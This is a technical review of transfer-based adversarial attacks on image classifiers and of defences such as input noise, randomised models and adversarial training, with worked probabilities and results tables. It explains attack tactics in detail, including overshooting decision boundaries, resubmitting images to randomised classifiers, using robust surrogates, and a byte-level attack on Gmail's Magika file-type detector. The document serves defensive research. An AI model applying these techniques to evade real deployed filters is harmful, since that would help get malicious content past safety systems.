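*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that for any single image, similarity between the models is only indirectly relevant. A finished image x + δ transfers if one of the target's decision boundaries separates it from x. With an input-noise defence, the target classifies x + δ + η, where η is a fresh draw of noise. The noise can therefore stop the attack only by moving the finished image back across the boundary.

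The chance of this is easy to calculate if the boundary is flat near the image. Let m be the distance from the finished image to the boundary, and let n be the unit vector that points straight back across it. The image returns to the correct class when the noise moves it by more than m in the direction n, that is, when n · η > m. Each pixel value gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the squares of the entries of n add up to 1, so n · η is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The probability of a return is

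P(return) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number of pixels does not appear in this formula.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.01, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 3.9, a large part of the 5.0 limit that Byun and colleagues set for an attacker. But almost all of the noise runs parallel to the decision boundary, and the component perpendicular to it has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The noise returns an adversarial example 0.02 past the boundary to the correct class in 2.3% of draws, and one 0.005 past it in 31%.

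By the same formula, an image that stops 0.005 short of the boundary crosses it in 31% of draws, so the noise also turns some failed transfers into successes. If the finished images are spread evenly on both sides of the boundary, the gains and losses cancel, and the success rate for a single submission stays the same. The noise lowers the success rate only if more images lie just past the boundary than just short of it. Even then it can do little, because only images within about 0.02 of the boundary have much chance of changing sides.

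Attackers who want their images to transfer usually push them well past the target's decision boundary. In the MNIST tests of Tramèr and colleagues, an adversarial perturbation reached the first model's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second model's boundary was 0.32 away along the same line. An attacker who used the full budget of 5 would overshoot both by about 3. The perpendicular distance past the second boundary, m, is smaller if the attack crosses at a shallow angle, but even a tenth of that overshoot is 0.3, or 30 times the standard deviation of the noise across the boundary. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations only just large enough to fool the surrogate transferred poorly, so attackers have a reason to overshoot even when the target adds no noise.

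### Where the flat boundary fails

The calculation is very sensitive to curvature because the noise moves the image so far sideways. Suppose the misclassified region is a ball of radius R, with the finished image just inside its surface. Noise of length 3.9 moves the image almost entirely sideways, which increases its distance from the centre by about 3.9²/(2R), or 7.5/R. The image usually leaves the ball if this increase is more than m. For m = 0.02, that happens when R is below about 376. The space of all possible images of this size is a cube with a diagonal of 388, so the noise would usually push the image out of a round misclassified region even on that scale. For m = 0.3, R would have to be below 25.

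A boundary that bends the other way helps the attacker, because the same sideways movement takes the image deeper into the wrong class. Real boundaries can bend one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, so these effects partly cancel and the net effect depends on the average curvature. Stevinson and colleagues cite work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showing that this average is small near natural images. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) cites a related result by Fawzi and colleagues that networks withstand random noise when their boundaries curve only slightly.

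Neither result guarantees that the boundary is nearly flat near an image that an attacker has moved far from the original. Liu and colleagues found a small pocket of misclassified images inside the region that VGG-16 classifies correctly. They suggest that such pockets could explain why some small perturbations fool one network and no other. If a transferred image landed in such a pocket on the target network, noise could easily push it out. The flat-boundary figures explain why small noise can fail against transfer, but finding out how many images the noise returns to the correct class requires a test on real networks.

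### Submitting the same image again

Fresh noise also means that an image that fails once may succeed when the attacker resubmits it, which would not happen with a deterministic model. If an image fools the target in 20% of noise draws, the probability that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The table applies this calculation to the flat boundary at σ = 0.01.

| Position of the finished image | Success without noise | Success with noise, one try | Success with noise, ten tries |
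|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 past the boundary | 100% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 past | 100% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 short | 0% | 31% | 97.5% |
| 0.01 short | 0% | 16% | 82% |
| 0.02 short | 0% | 2.3% | 21% |

With ten tries, the attacker still succeeds with almost all the images that would have worked without noise, and also with many that would have failed. The defence then does worse against this attack than no defence.

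An attacker can submit the same image to a randomised classifier until it makes a mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. If the classifier draws fresh noise for each query and labels the image correctly with probability p, it is correct on all N queries with probability pᴺ, which falls as N grows. A classifier that reuses the same noise gives the same answer every time, so repeating the query doesn't help the attacker.

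They tested the idea with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the answers into votes of various sizes, and compared the result with a version that used the same noise patterns for every prediction. Repeated attempts made the randomised version less robust at every vote size, including the original method's 100 copies. With one copy per vote, this is an input-noise defence. They used unaltered test images and a network trained on heavy noise, so their percentages are weak evidence about transferred examples at σ = 0.01, but the argument about repetition does not depend on either choice.

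The comparison with a deterministic model is slightly unfair, because an attacker could also get new chances against that model by making small random changes to the image before each submission. But those changes would use up part of the attacker's perturbation budget, whereas the defender's noise uses none of it. Random noise of length 3.9 leaves only about 3.2 of an ℓ2 budget of 5.0 for the attack itself.

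Reusing one fixed noise pattern would stop the repetition, but it would also make the model deterministic again and give query-based attackers exact outputs to compare. A defender could instead derive the pattern from the image and a secret key, so that identical images get identical noise, but an attacker could then get a new pattern by slightly changing a single pixel.

Resubmitting the same example helps only if one mistake is enough for the attacker, as when a single banned picture has to get past a filter. An operator can also easily spot and block a series of identical submissions, although ten submissions are still far fewer than the thousands that most query-based attacks need.

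### Where surrogates come from

The simplest source of transferred examples is a public model. Liu and colleagues built adversarial images on downloaded ImageNet networks and submitted them to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They did not know its training data or model type, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they did not query it to build a surrogate. Most of their untargeted images fooled the service. They also made images meant to produce a particular wrong label. The researchers judged that 57% of those built on VGG-16 and 76% of those built on four networks at once got labels unrelated to their true content. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, got labels close to the intended one.

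An attacker can also train a surrogate on data like the target's. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied this approach on the system that checks Gmail attachments in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. A neural network called Magika identifies each file's type so that Gmail can send the file to a malware scanner for that type. If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the file goes to the wrong scanner.

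The live test on Gmail was a white-box attack on Magika, not a transfer, because Google had published Magika's parameters and Gmail used the same ones. An attacker could therefore compute gradients directly. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases without damaging the file. For the live test, the researchers removed the file extension from a malicious PDF so that it would reach Magika, then sent it through Gmail to a second account of their own, with Google's permission.

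The researchers then tested in the laboratory whether a privately retrained copy would be safer. They trained surrogates on files from similar sources, with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. Attacks that changed ten bytes fooled the target 35% of the time when built on one surrogate, compared with 90% for white-box attacks, which use the target's own parameters. Attacks built on many surrogates together came close to the white-box result.

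Changing which parts of each file the target read, and keeping the choice secret, sharply reduced transfer at first. But an attacker who trained enough surrogates with different guesses about those parts raised the transfer rate above 90%. An attacker who sent probe files to narrow down the choice needed fewer surrogates.

Adversarial training helped against small changes but not against changes larger than those used in training. It also reduced clean accuracy from 99% to 97% when the training used changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% at fifteen bytes. The defence that Google adopted uses a secret key to scramble the input with one round of the AES cipher before it reaches the network. Against this defence, even an attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

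These results concern files, where the attacker can change a few bytes by any amount, so the percentages do not carry over to images. The researchers also did not test Gaussian input noise. But the contrast between the defences fits the account of transfer above. After retraining alone, the network still made many of the same mistakes as the surrogates. The cipher made the target learn from differently scrambled inputs, so surrogates trained with other keys were much less useful. Small Gaussian noise does not change the network's parameters or boundaries.

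### Training a surrogate on noisy answers

The noise has no effect on a surrogate that the attacker downloads or trains on separate data. It could affect the surrogate's training only if the attacker sends images to the target and uses its predictions as training labels. According to Liu and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues used this approach against machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, with a training set they synthesised.

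Small noise probably does little to stop an attacker from training a surrogate on the network's answers. Byun and colleagues found that noise changed 2.1% of labels on clean CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, an attacker who labelled 10,000 such images with one query each would get about 210 labels that differ from the network's noise-free answers. Scores would also remain useful, because a surrogate learns from their values, which range from 0 to 1, rather than from tiny differences between two answers, and training on thousands of images averages out much of the error. This is an inference from the size of the noise, not a measured result for surrogates trained this way.

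The inference is weaker for synthetic queries. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) explains that the method of Papernot and colleagues moves its samples towards the nearest decision boundary to locate it with few queries. Noise changes labels far more often near the boundary, about 25% of the time in the decision-based attacks on CIFAR-10, so a surrogate trained mostly on such images would learn from many wrong labels.

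An attacker can repeat a query when the answer looks unreliable. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker probing a randomised classifier that separates malicious inputs from legitimate ones. The attacker sent each exploratory input several times and discarded those with inconsistent answers, which raised the paper's measure of attack success by 16.7%. The paper did not test surrogate training on images, but the same filter would work there and would discard few of them. On clean CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.01, two queries would return different labels for at most about 4% of images.

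## What experiments show about randomised defences under transfer

If small noise hardly changes a network's mistakes, a randomised defence should help a lot against query-based attacks and very little against transferred images. Four studies test parts of this prediction on networks without adversarial training. They randomise a network's hidden layers, its outputs, its weights, or the size and position of the input image. None measures plain Gaussian input noise under a purely transfer-based attack, so they are indirect evidence about the Small Noise Defense.

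### The same defences under three types of attack

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks against 16 models, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. The randomised defence on CIFAR-10 was random self-ensemble (RSE), which adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions over that noise. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The score-based attacks could use up to 20,000 queries per image.

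| Attack | Type | Undefended network | RSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6% | 86.1% | −6.5 |
| FGSM | transfer-based | 72.9% | 62.0% | −10.9 |
| BIM | transfer-based | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| MIM | transfer-based | 71.5% | 59.8% | −11.7 |
| DIM | transfer-based | 73.3% | 60.2% | −13.1 |
| NES | score-based | 0.0% | 79.7% | +79.7 |
| SPSA | score-based | 0.0% | 78.7% | +78.7 |
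| NATTACK | score-based | 0.0% | 48.6% | +48.6 |

FGSM takes a single gradient step on the surrogate, and BIM takes several. MIM adds momentum to those steps, and DIM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient.

RSE gained between 49 and 80 points against the score-based attacks, but it did worse than the undefended network against every transfer-based attack. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of that deficit. BIM lowered accuracy from its clean level by 22.3 points for the undefended network and 26.1 points for RSE.

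The comparison has two weaknesses. First, RSE used a VGG network and the undefended model was a ResNet-56, so the architecture may account for some of the difference. Second, the surrogate was an adversarially trained network, and it produced fairly weak attacks on the undefended network, which still classified more than 70% of the images correctly. Dong and colleagues chose this surrogate because adversarial images built on the other models rarely fooled the adversarially trained targets in the benchmark.

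JPEG compression, another defence in the benchmark, ran on the same ResNet-56 as the undefended model and involves no randomness. Its accuracy under transfer was between 58.9% and 62.8%, similar to RSE's, and neither defence improved on the undefended network. Under the score-based attacks, however, the accuracy of JPEG compression never exceeded 2.1%. Randomness is therefore the most likely reason for RSE's success against those attacks.

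The gains against score-based attacks probably overstate RSE's robustness. Every defence faced the same attack settings, and NES and SPSA took probing steps of only 0.001, which makes them very sensitive to noise. NATTACK samples from a much wider distribution, with a variance of 0.1, and did far more damage. This fits the earlier finding that the noise has to be large relative to the attacker's step for the defence to work.

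Dong and colleagues also found RSE more resistant than the other defences to the decision-based attacks, Boundary and Evolutionary, when they plotted accuracy against the ℓ2 budget and the number of queries. They attribute this to RSE's random predictions.

Dong and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark included two defences that randomise the input. Random resizing and padding lowered the clean accuracy of an Inception v3 network from 78.0% to 77.0%, and a certified method called RandMix lowered it to 52.4%. Both were usually more accurate than the other defences under score-based and decision-based attacks. The paper does not claim this advantage under transfer attacks, which used an ordinary ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

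### When an exact copy makes a poor surrogate

Defences can also add noise to the network's outputs. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.0001 to the class probabilities at inference. This cut the success rate of ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient pixel by pixel, from 69% to 3% on ImageNet.

Their transfer test evaluated a second defence, which adds noise only during training. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 while adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to its logits. An attacker who knew the target's architecture and had its training set trained a surrogate, attacked it, and sent the target the images that fooled the surrogate. The researchers varied how much noise was used to train the surrogate.

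Images built on a surrogate trained without noise were very successful, but the success rate fell sharply when the attacker copied the defender's noisy training. Copying the target more closely therefore made the attack weaker, contrary to what an attacker might expect.

The reason lies in how the noise changes the logits. To get the right answer despite the noise, the network has to put the true class far ahead of the others. Park and colleagues show that each training step pushes the true class's logit above that of a randomly chosen class by a margin of order

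σ √(ln K),

where K is the number of classes. For σ = 100 and ten classes, this is about 150. A rival class that far behind gets a probability of around e⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then all but disappears, and an attacker who follows it has no direction to move in. Park and colleagues describe the attacker as stuck in a local maximum, but a vanishing gradient would explain the results equally well.

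The white-box tests support the idea that the noise-trained network masks its gradient. Under PGD, its accuracy was 88.07% with the cross-entropy loss but 0.0% with a loss that compares the logits directly. The network was easy to fool once the attacker had a usable gradient, and a surrogate trained without noise supplies one. A surrogate trained with matching noise masks its own gradient too, so the adversarial images built on it are poor.

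Park and colleagues conclude that transfer-based attacks can easily defeat the method, and they suggest combining it with adversarial training. They had already tested this combination against white-box attacks. Under the logit-based loss, it raised accuracy from 0.0% to 42.09%, but adversarial training alone reached 48.61%. The output noise therefore made the adversarially trained network less robust to the stronger attack, although it raised clean accuracy from 86.30% to 88.92%. They did not run the transfer test on the combination, so their recommendation for transfer is an inference from these white-box results.

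### Random weights and random networks

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, reach a more favourable conclusion about randomness. They argue that transfer "should not be automatically assumed" and that randomness can defeat an attacker with a limited perturbation budget. They tested two defences on small convolutional networks:

- The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a trained network.
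- The second trains 10, 20 or 50 networks from different random starting points and picks one at random for each query.

The attacker knows everything about one fixed network and builds the adversarial image on it, but does not know which noise or network the defender will use to classify the image. In the main test, the attacker searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. The confidence parameter k sets how far the wrong label's logit must exceed all the others. At k = 0, the attacker stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, and a larger k pushes the image further past it.

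The table shows the accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean images was about 84%.

| Confidence k | Average ℓ2 change | No randomness | Noise on weights | Random choice among 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 58.9% |

The weight noise is the closer analogue of small input noise. It barely reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 99.3% on MNIST. It worked well against images that had only just crossed the boundary, but failed almost completely once the attacker aimed for higher confidence by raising k to 10, which required no knowledge of the noise. The images made at k = 10 had an average ℓ2 change of 0.71, still below the 1.0 that Byun and colleagues allow on the same dataset. On MNIST, accuracy with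 weight noise fell from 66.3% at k = 0 to 0.0% at k = 5.

The 69.7% is also higher than the flat-boundary calculation predicts, since under that calculation symmetric noise returns an image on the boundary to its correct class only half the time. Either the boundary curves around small misclassified pockets near these images, or noise on the weights acts differently from noise on the pixels. The small noise exceeded the prediction only very close to the boundary.

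Some of the other results look better for weight noise. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was still 48.1% at k = 10, with an average ℓ2 change of 1.03. Under an untargeted ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.03, weight noise raised accuracy from 37.8% to 76.9%. But that ℓ∞ attack was weak, because it left an undefended network with 37.8% accuracy even though the attacker had full access to it. BIM left the undefended ResNet-56 of Dong and colleagues with 0.0% at almost the same budget. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the attack was inefficient against a single fixed network.

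The pool of networks held up much better than the weight noise, with 58.9% accuracy even at k = 20. Using a pool randomises the model much more, because each network has its own decision boundaries. It need not reduce clean accuracy, but the defender has to train and store many networks and keep most of them secret. The pool also protected traffic-sign classifiers less well. At k = 0, with a pool of ten, accuracy was 73.5% on attacked signs and 96.1% on clean ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the weights of the traffic-sign networks varied less between training runs, and they give this as the reason attacks transferred more easily between them.

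An attacker can also resubmit the same image until the defender happens to pick the network the image was built on. The chance of this within ten tries is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten networks and 18% with 50. Some images will also fool other networks in the pool, so the real success rate would be higher.

Zhou and colleagues also considered an attacker who builds adversarial images on an ensemble of ten networks. The defender used a different ensemble of ten, drawn from the same pool of 100. This defence worked at k = 0 but was much less effective from k = 10. Larger noise on the weights made the defending ensemble more accurate on high-confidence adversarial images, but less accurate on clean images and on adversarial images that had barely crossed the decision boundary.

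### How much randomness a transferred image can survive

The studies differ mainly in how much randomness they use relative to how far the attacker pushes the image. Noise that leaves clean accuracy intact is too weak to move most clean images across a decision boundary, but it can still correct a transferred adversarial image that lies much closer to the boundary. If the attacker pushes the image further across, the defender needs larger noise, which also changes the model's predictions on clean images.

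According to the flat-boundary formula, noise at σ = 0.25, a common setting for certified smoothing, restores the correct label in about 12% of draws for an image 0.3 past the boundary. Reaching 31% takes σ = 0.6. In tests by Zimmer and colleagues, far weaker noise already reduced clean accuracy sharply. Training on noisy images would recover some of that loss, but the defence would then require retraining the network rather than adding a line of code to an existing one.

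Heavy noise does not guarantee robustness either. Park and colleagues trained and tested Wide ResNets with noise after every convolutional layer. At a standard deviation of 10, clean accuracy was 66.36%, compared with 95.32% without a defence, and white-box PGD still reduced accuracy to about 0.1%. A white-box attack is a harder test than transfer, but the result shows that a defence can greatly reduce clean accuracy and still give almost no protection against such an attack.

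### Transfer-based attacks in 2025

Dong and colleagues used attacks from 2019 or earlier, which are a poor guide to what an attacker can do now. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RaPA* that one reason many transferred images fail is that they depend too heavily on a few of the surrogate's parameters. The researchers built images on a ResNet-50 with several methods, then deleted the 0.5% of its parameters that mattered most to each attack. For DI, an older method that resizes and pads the image at random, success on the ResNet-50 itself fell from 98.2% to 16.0%. Deleting the least important 0.5% made no difference.

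Their own attack, Random Parameter Pruning Attack (RaPA), stops the image from relying on any small group of parameters. At each step, the attacker does the following:

- sets each parameter in the surrogate's linear and normalisation layers to zero with a small probability p, which is 0.05 for ResNet-50
- computes the gradient on the thinned network, repeats this with fresh random deletions, and averages the results
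- moves the image along the averaged gradient and projects it back into the perturbation budget.

Su and colleagues justify this with an approximation. If L is the loss that the attacker minimises and θᵢ is a parameter of the surrogate, the average loss over random deletions is roughly

L + [p(1 − p)/2] · Σᵢ (∂²L/∂θᵢ²) θᵢ².

The sum measures how much the attack depends on each parameter, so minimising the whole expression discourages heavy reliance on a few of them. The derivation drops a first-order term that also shrinks in proportion to p, so it works better as an explanation of the design than as proof that the design works. The experiments are more convincing, because RaPA's images still succeeded 64.5% of the time on ResNet-50 after its most important 0.5% of parameters were deleted.

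This procedure closely resembles the weight noise of Zhou and colleagues, except that the attacker applies the randomness to the surrogate. Images that still fool the surrogate when its weights change at random will probably also fool a target whose weights undergo small random changes, although Su and colleagues did not test that defence.

The experiments mostly measured targeted success, where the target model must output a specific wrong label. This is much harder than causing just any mistake, as Liu and colleagues found on Clarifai.com. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, RaPA produced the intended label on nine other convolutional networks 88.0% of the time on average, compared with 35.2% for DI.

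Transfer to a different type of architecture is still harder. From the same surrogate, RaPA's success rate averaged 45.0% across five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, while DI's averaged 2.3%. Using five surrogates raised RaPA's average to 63.3%. CLIP was the most resistant of the six models, with a success rate of 15.6% from the ordinary surrogate and 25.9% from one retrained to make attacks transfer better.

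Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, have little room left to improve. Su and colleagues report that CFM, an attack from 2023, achieved an average untargeted success rate of 98.2% across 16 target models. Wang and colleagues tested GRA under the same perturbation budget, and it did much worse on a vision transformer. They allowed only ten gradient steps, whereas Su and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 by default, with five gradient computations per step. The additional computation probably explains part of the difference, and it requires no queries to the target model.

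Su and colleagues also attacked defended targets, including a ResNet-18 with random resizing and padding. The table compares how often targeted attacks succeeded with and without that defence, using adversarial images generated on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | No defence | Random resizing and padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 60.1% | 41.1% | −19.0 |
| RDI | 80.6% | 71.3% | −9.3 |
| SI | 82.9% | 78.8% | −4.1 |
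| Admix | 83.2% | 78.6% | −4.6 |
| BSR | 87.9% | 83.4% | −4.5 |
| ODI | 77.5% | 76.1% | −1.4 |
| CFM | 92.0% | 89.3% | −2.7 |
| RaPA | 93.0% | 92.7% | −0.3 |

The defence lowered the success rate of the oldest and weakest attack by 19 points but had almost no effect on the strongest. Attacks that succeeded more often without the defence generally lost less to it, as one would expect if stronger attacks push their images further past the target's boundary. ODI, which renders the image on three-dimensional objects while building it, was an exception. The table may overstate the defence's benefit, because an image that misses its intended label can still get another wrong one.

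Much heavier randomisation stopped most of these images from getting their intended label. DiffPure adds a lot of noise to the input, then reconstructs a clean picture with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. RaPA's targeted success rate on a ResNet-50 fell from 98.2% without a defence to 4.0% with DiffPure, and no other attack exceeded 0.7% against DiffPure. These figures do not show how often DiffPure restored the correct label. DiffPure also needs far more computation than adding small input noise, because it runs an image generator on every query.

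## What adversarial training does to transferred examples

Small input noise moves an image only about 0.01 towards or away from the decision boundary, which is rarely enough to undo a transferred attack. Adversarial training moves the boundary, so it provides nearly all of the protection against transferred attacks when the two defences are combined.

### How the boundary moves

A linear classifier is the simplest case. Suppose the margin is ℓ(x) = w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each pixel value, and the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. The most harmful change subtracts ε from pixel values with a positive weight and adds ε to those with a negative weight. The margin then falls to

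ℓ(x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ordinary training rewards a high ℓ(x), while adversarial training rewards a high value of the whole expression. If the expression is positive for an image, the boundary is more than ε away in the ℓ∞ norm, and no change within the budget can alter the answer. This holds however the attacker found the change.

Deep networks have no such formula for the worst case, and training achieves the goal for only some images. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change up to ε. A transferred image within the same budget contains one of those changes, so accuracy under a transfer-based attack can't be lower than robust accuracy. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running strong white-box attacks, which give an upper bound because a better attack might fool more images. They usually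 use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank defended models.

*RobustBlack* tested nine defended ImageNet models from that leaderboard with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under a white-box attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 34.96%, and the best of the nine, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, had 59.56%. Even Swin-L is therefore wrong on about 40% of images, including those it misclassifies without an attack. Adversarial training blocks transfer only if transfer-based attacks succeed on few of the images that white-box attacks do.

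### Single-step, ensemble and multi-step training

The form of adversarial training that takes the least compute approximates the inner maximisation with one gradient step. But the network can then lower its training loss without becoming more robust, by distorting the loss surface near each training image so that the single step produces a harmless perturbation. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues explain in *PUBDEF* (2023) that single-step training tends to settle on such weak perturbations, which leaves the network poorly protected against transfer. Transfer attacks avoid the target's misleading gradient because the attacker uses a surrogate's gradient instead.

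According to *RobustBlack*, Papernot and colleagues found in their early work on surrogates that training on small perturbations only masked the gradient, and their attack got past the defence when they doubled the perturbation budget. Training on larger perturbations did improve robustness.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and others developed, addresses this weakness. Its training data includes adversarial examples built on other, already trained networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient, because they don't depend on its parameters. Byun and colleagues recommend this method, among others, for use with their noise.

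Byun and colleagues tested multi-step adversarial training, which uses PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so one misleading gradient hinders the attack less. Free adversarial training needs less computation. It processes each batch of images several times in a row, and each backward pass computes the gradients for both the perturbation and the network's parameters, so the developer can update both at once.

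Other transfer defences train several networks together so that their weaknesses differ. Sitawarin and colleagues tested two of them, DVERGE and TRS, on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of a large set of transfer-based attacks. Accuracy was 33.4% for DVERGE and 30.1% for TRS. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6% and 66.7%, but a single adversarially trained network reached 68.8% on its own. Most of the protection in these combinations therefore seems to come from adversarial training.

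### Attacks built on ordinary surrogates

Adversarial training is very effective against an attacker who uses an undefended surrogate. *RobustBlack* used an undefended WideResNet-50-2 to create adversarial images and tested them on two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. An attack counted as successful if it changed the network's prediction.

| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Undefended, 16/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
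|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| TI-FGSM | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
| GHOST | 64.5% | 1.7% | 94.4% | 11.3% |

MI-FGSM (momentum) and DI-FGSM (random resizing) are the attacks that Dong and colleagues call MIM and DIM. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient to make the attack depend less on exact pixel positions. Admix blends in other photographs, and GHOST randomly rescales connections inside the surrogate to imitate many networks. More computation helped little, as running TI-FGSM for five times as many steps at 16/255 raised its success rate on the adversarially trained network from 15.6% to 18.7%.

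At 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images and the query-based Square attack on 16.1% against the same adversarially trained network. Adversarial images from ordinary surrogates therefore exploit only a small part of the network's remaining weaknesses. Without input noise, a query-based attacker is a much greater threat to this network than a transfer-based attacker with an ordinary surrogate.

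A high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee equally good protection against transfer. One model combines an adversarially trained network with an undefended one to recover clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 58.50%, close to Swin-L's, but DI-FGSM succeeded on 2.65% of images against it at 4/255, compared with 0.85% for Swin-L and 2.20% for the much less robust ResNet-50. All three rates are low, but mixing in an undefended network to improve accuracy gives up some of the protection. *RobustBlack* suggests that this is because the undefended network shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates.

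### Attacks built on robust surrogates

Researchers publish many adversarially trained networks, so an attacker can also download one and use it as the surrogate. *RobustBlack* tested this by repeating its attacks with a robust WideResNet-101-2 and comparing it with an undefended network of the same architecture. For the attacks that use several surrogates, it changed the ensembles.

Robust surrogates lowered attack success against the undefended ResNet-50 by 35.19 percentage points on average. GHOST's success rate, for example, fell from 49.36% to 17.95%. Robust surrogates raised attack success against robust targets by 6.42 points on average. GHOST's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

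The largest figure for Swin-L comes from BASES, whose success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. BASES is a hybrid attack that queries the target to adjust the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble, so its result isn't purely transfer-based. The robust ensemble also included Swin-B, a smaller network from the same family, trained by the same research group. GHOST is a better test of the premise because it sent no queries while building its images and its surrogate had a different architecture. Its success rate on Swin-L was about a third of AutoAttack's 25.98%.

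*RobustBlack* concludes from these results that robust surrogates may not be suitable for adapting an attack, because the final success rates are still low. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to fool a model on most images, but an attacker who needs only one success among many images would benefit greatly from an increase from 0.53% to 8.16%. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries 20 different images has about a 10% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and about an 82% chance at the higher rate.

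The gradients help to explain the results. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, *RobustBlack* found that the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. *Defense That Attacks* examined which pixels influenced two versions of a DenseNet-121 on a photograph of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. This is only one photograph, but it fits the broader pattern. Adversarial training makes the target less sensitive to the fragile details that attacks on ordinary surrogates mostly exploit. An attack on a robust surrogate has to exploit a weakness that survives adversarial training, and the target often shares it.

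### How much the surrogate's robustness matters

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a larger test of nine attacks on 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench. The surrogates were undefended models and the defended models with the worst, median and best robust accuracy. The table shows the increase in the targets' error rates in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

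| Targets | Budget | Undefended surrogates | Worst defended | Median defended | Best defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 4/255 | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Defended, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The averages include some weak attacks. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with undefended surrogates added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate. The best attack with a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM, added 17.2 points, raising the total error from 12.3% to 29.5%. It made the defended models misclassify roughly one in five of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that benchmarks which use only undefended surrogates badly underestimate transfer.

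Adversarial training still helps greatly within these budgets. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack produced a 98.4% error rate. On ImageNet, the highest error rates were 71.1% for undefended targets and 36.5% for defended ones, even though the attacker could choose the best surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues then tested whether more robust surrogates produce better attacks on defended models. They divided 68 defended CIFAR-10 models into ten groups by robust accuracy, picked one at random from each group, and used each of these ten as a surrogate to attack all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor.

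This is weak evidence of no effect. With only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship. It also compared defended surrogates only with one another, so the result is compatible with the finding in *RobustBlack* that defended surrogates do better than undefended ones against robust targets. An attacker apparently benefits from using an adversarially trained surrogate, but may gain little by finding the most robust one.

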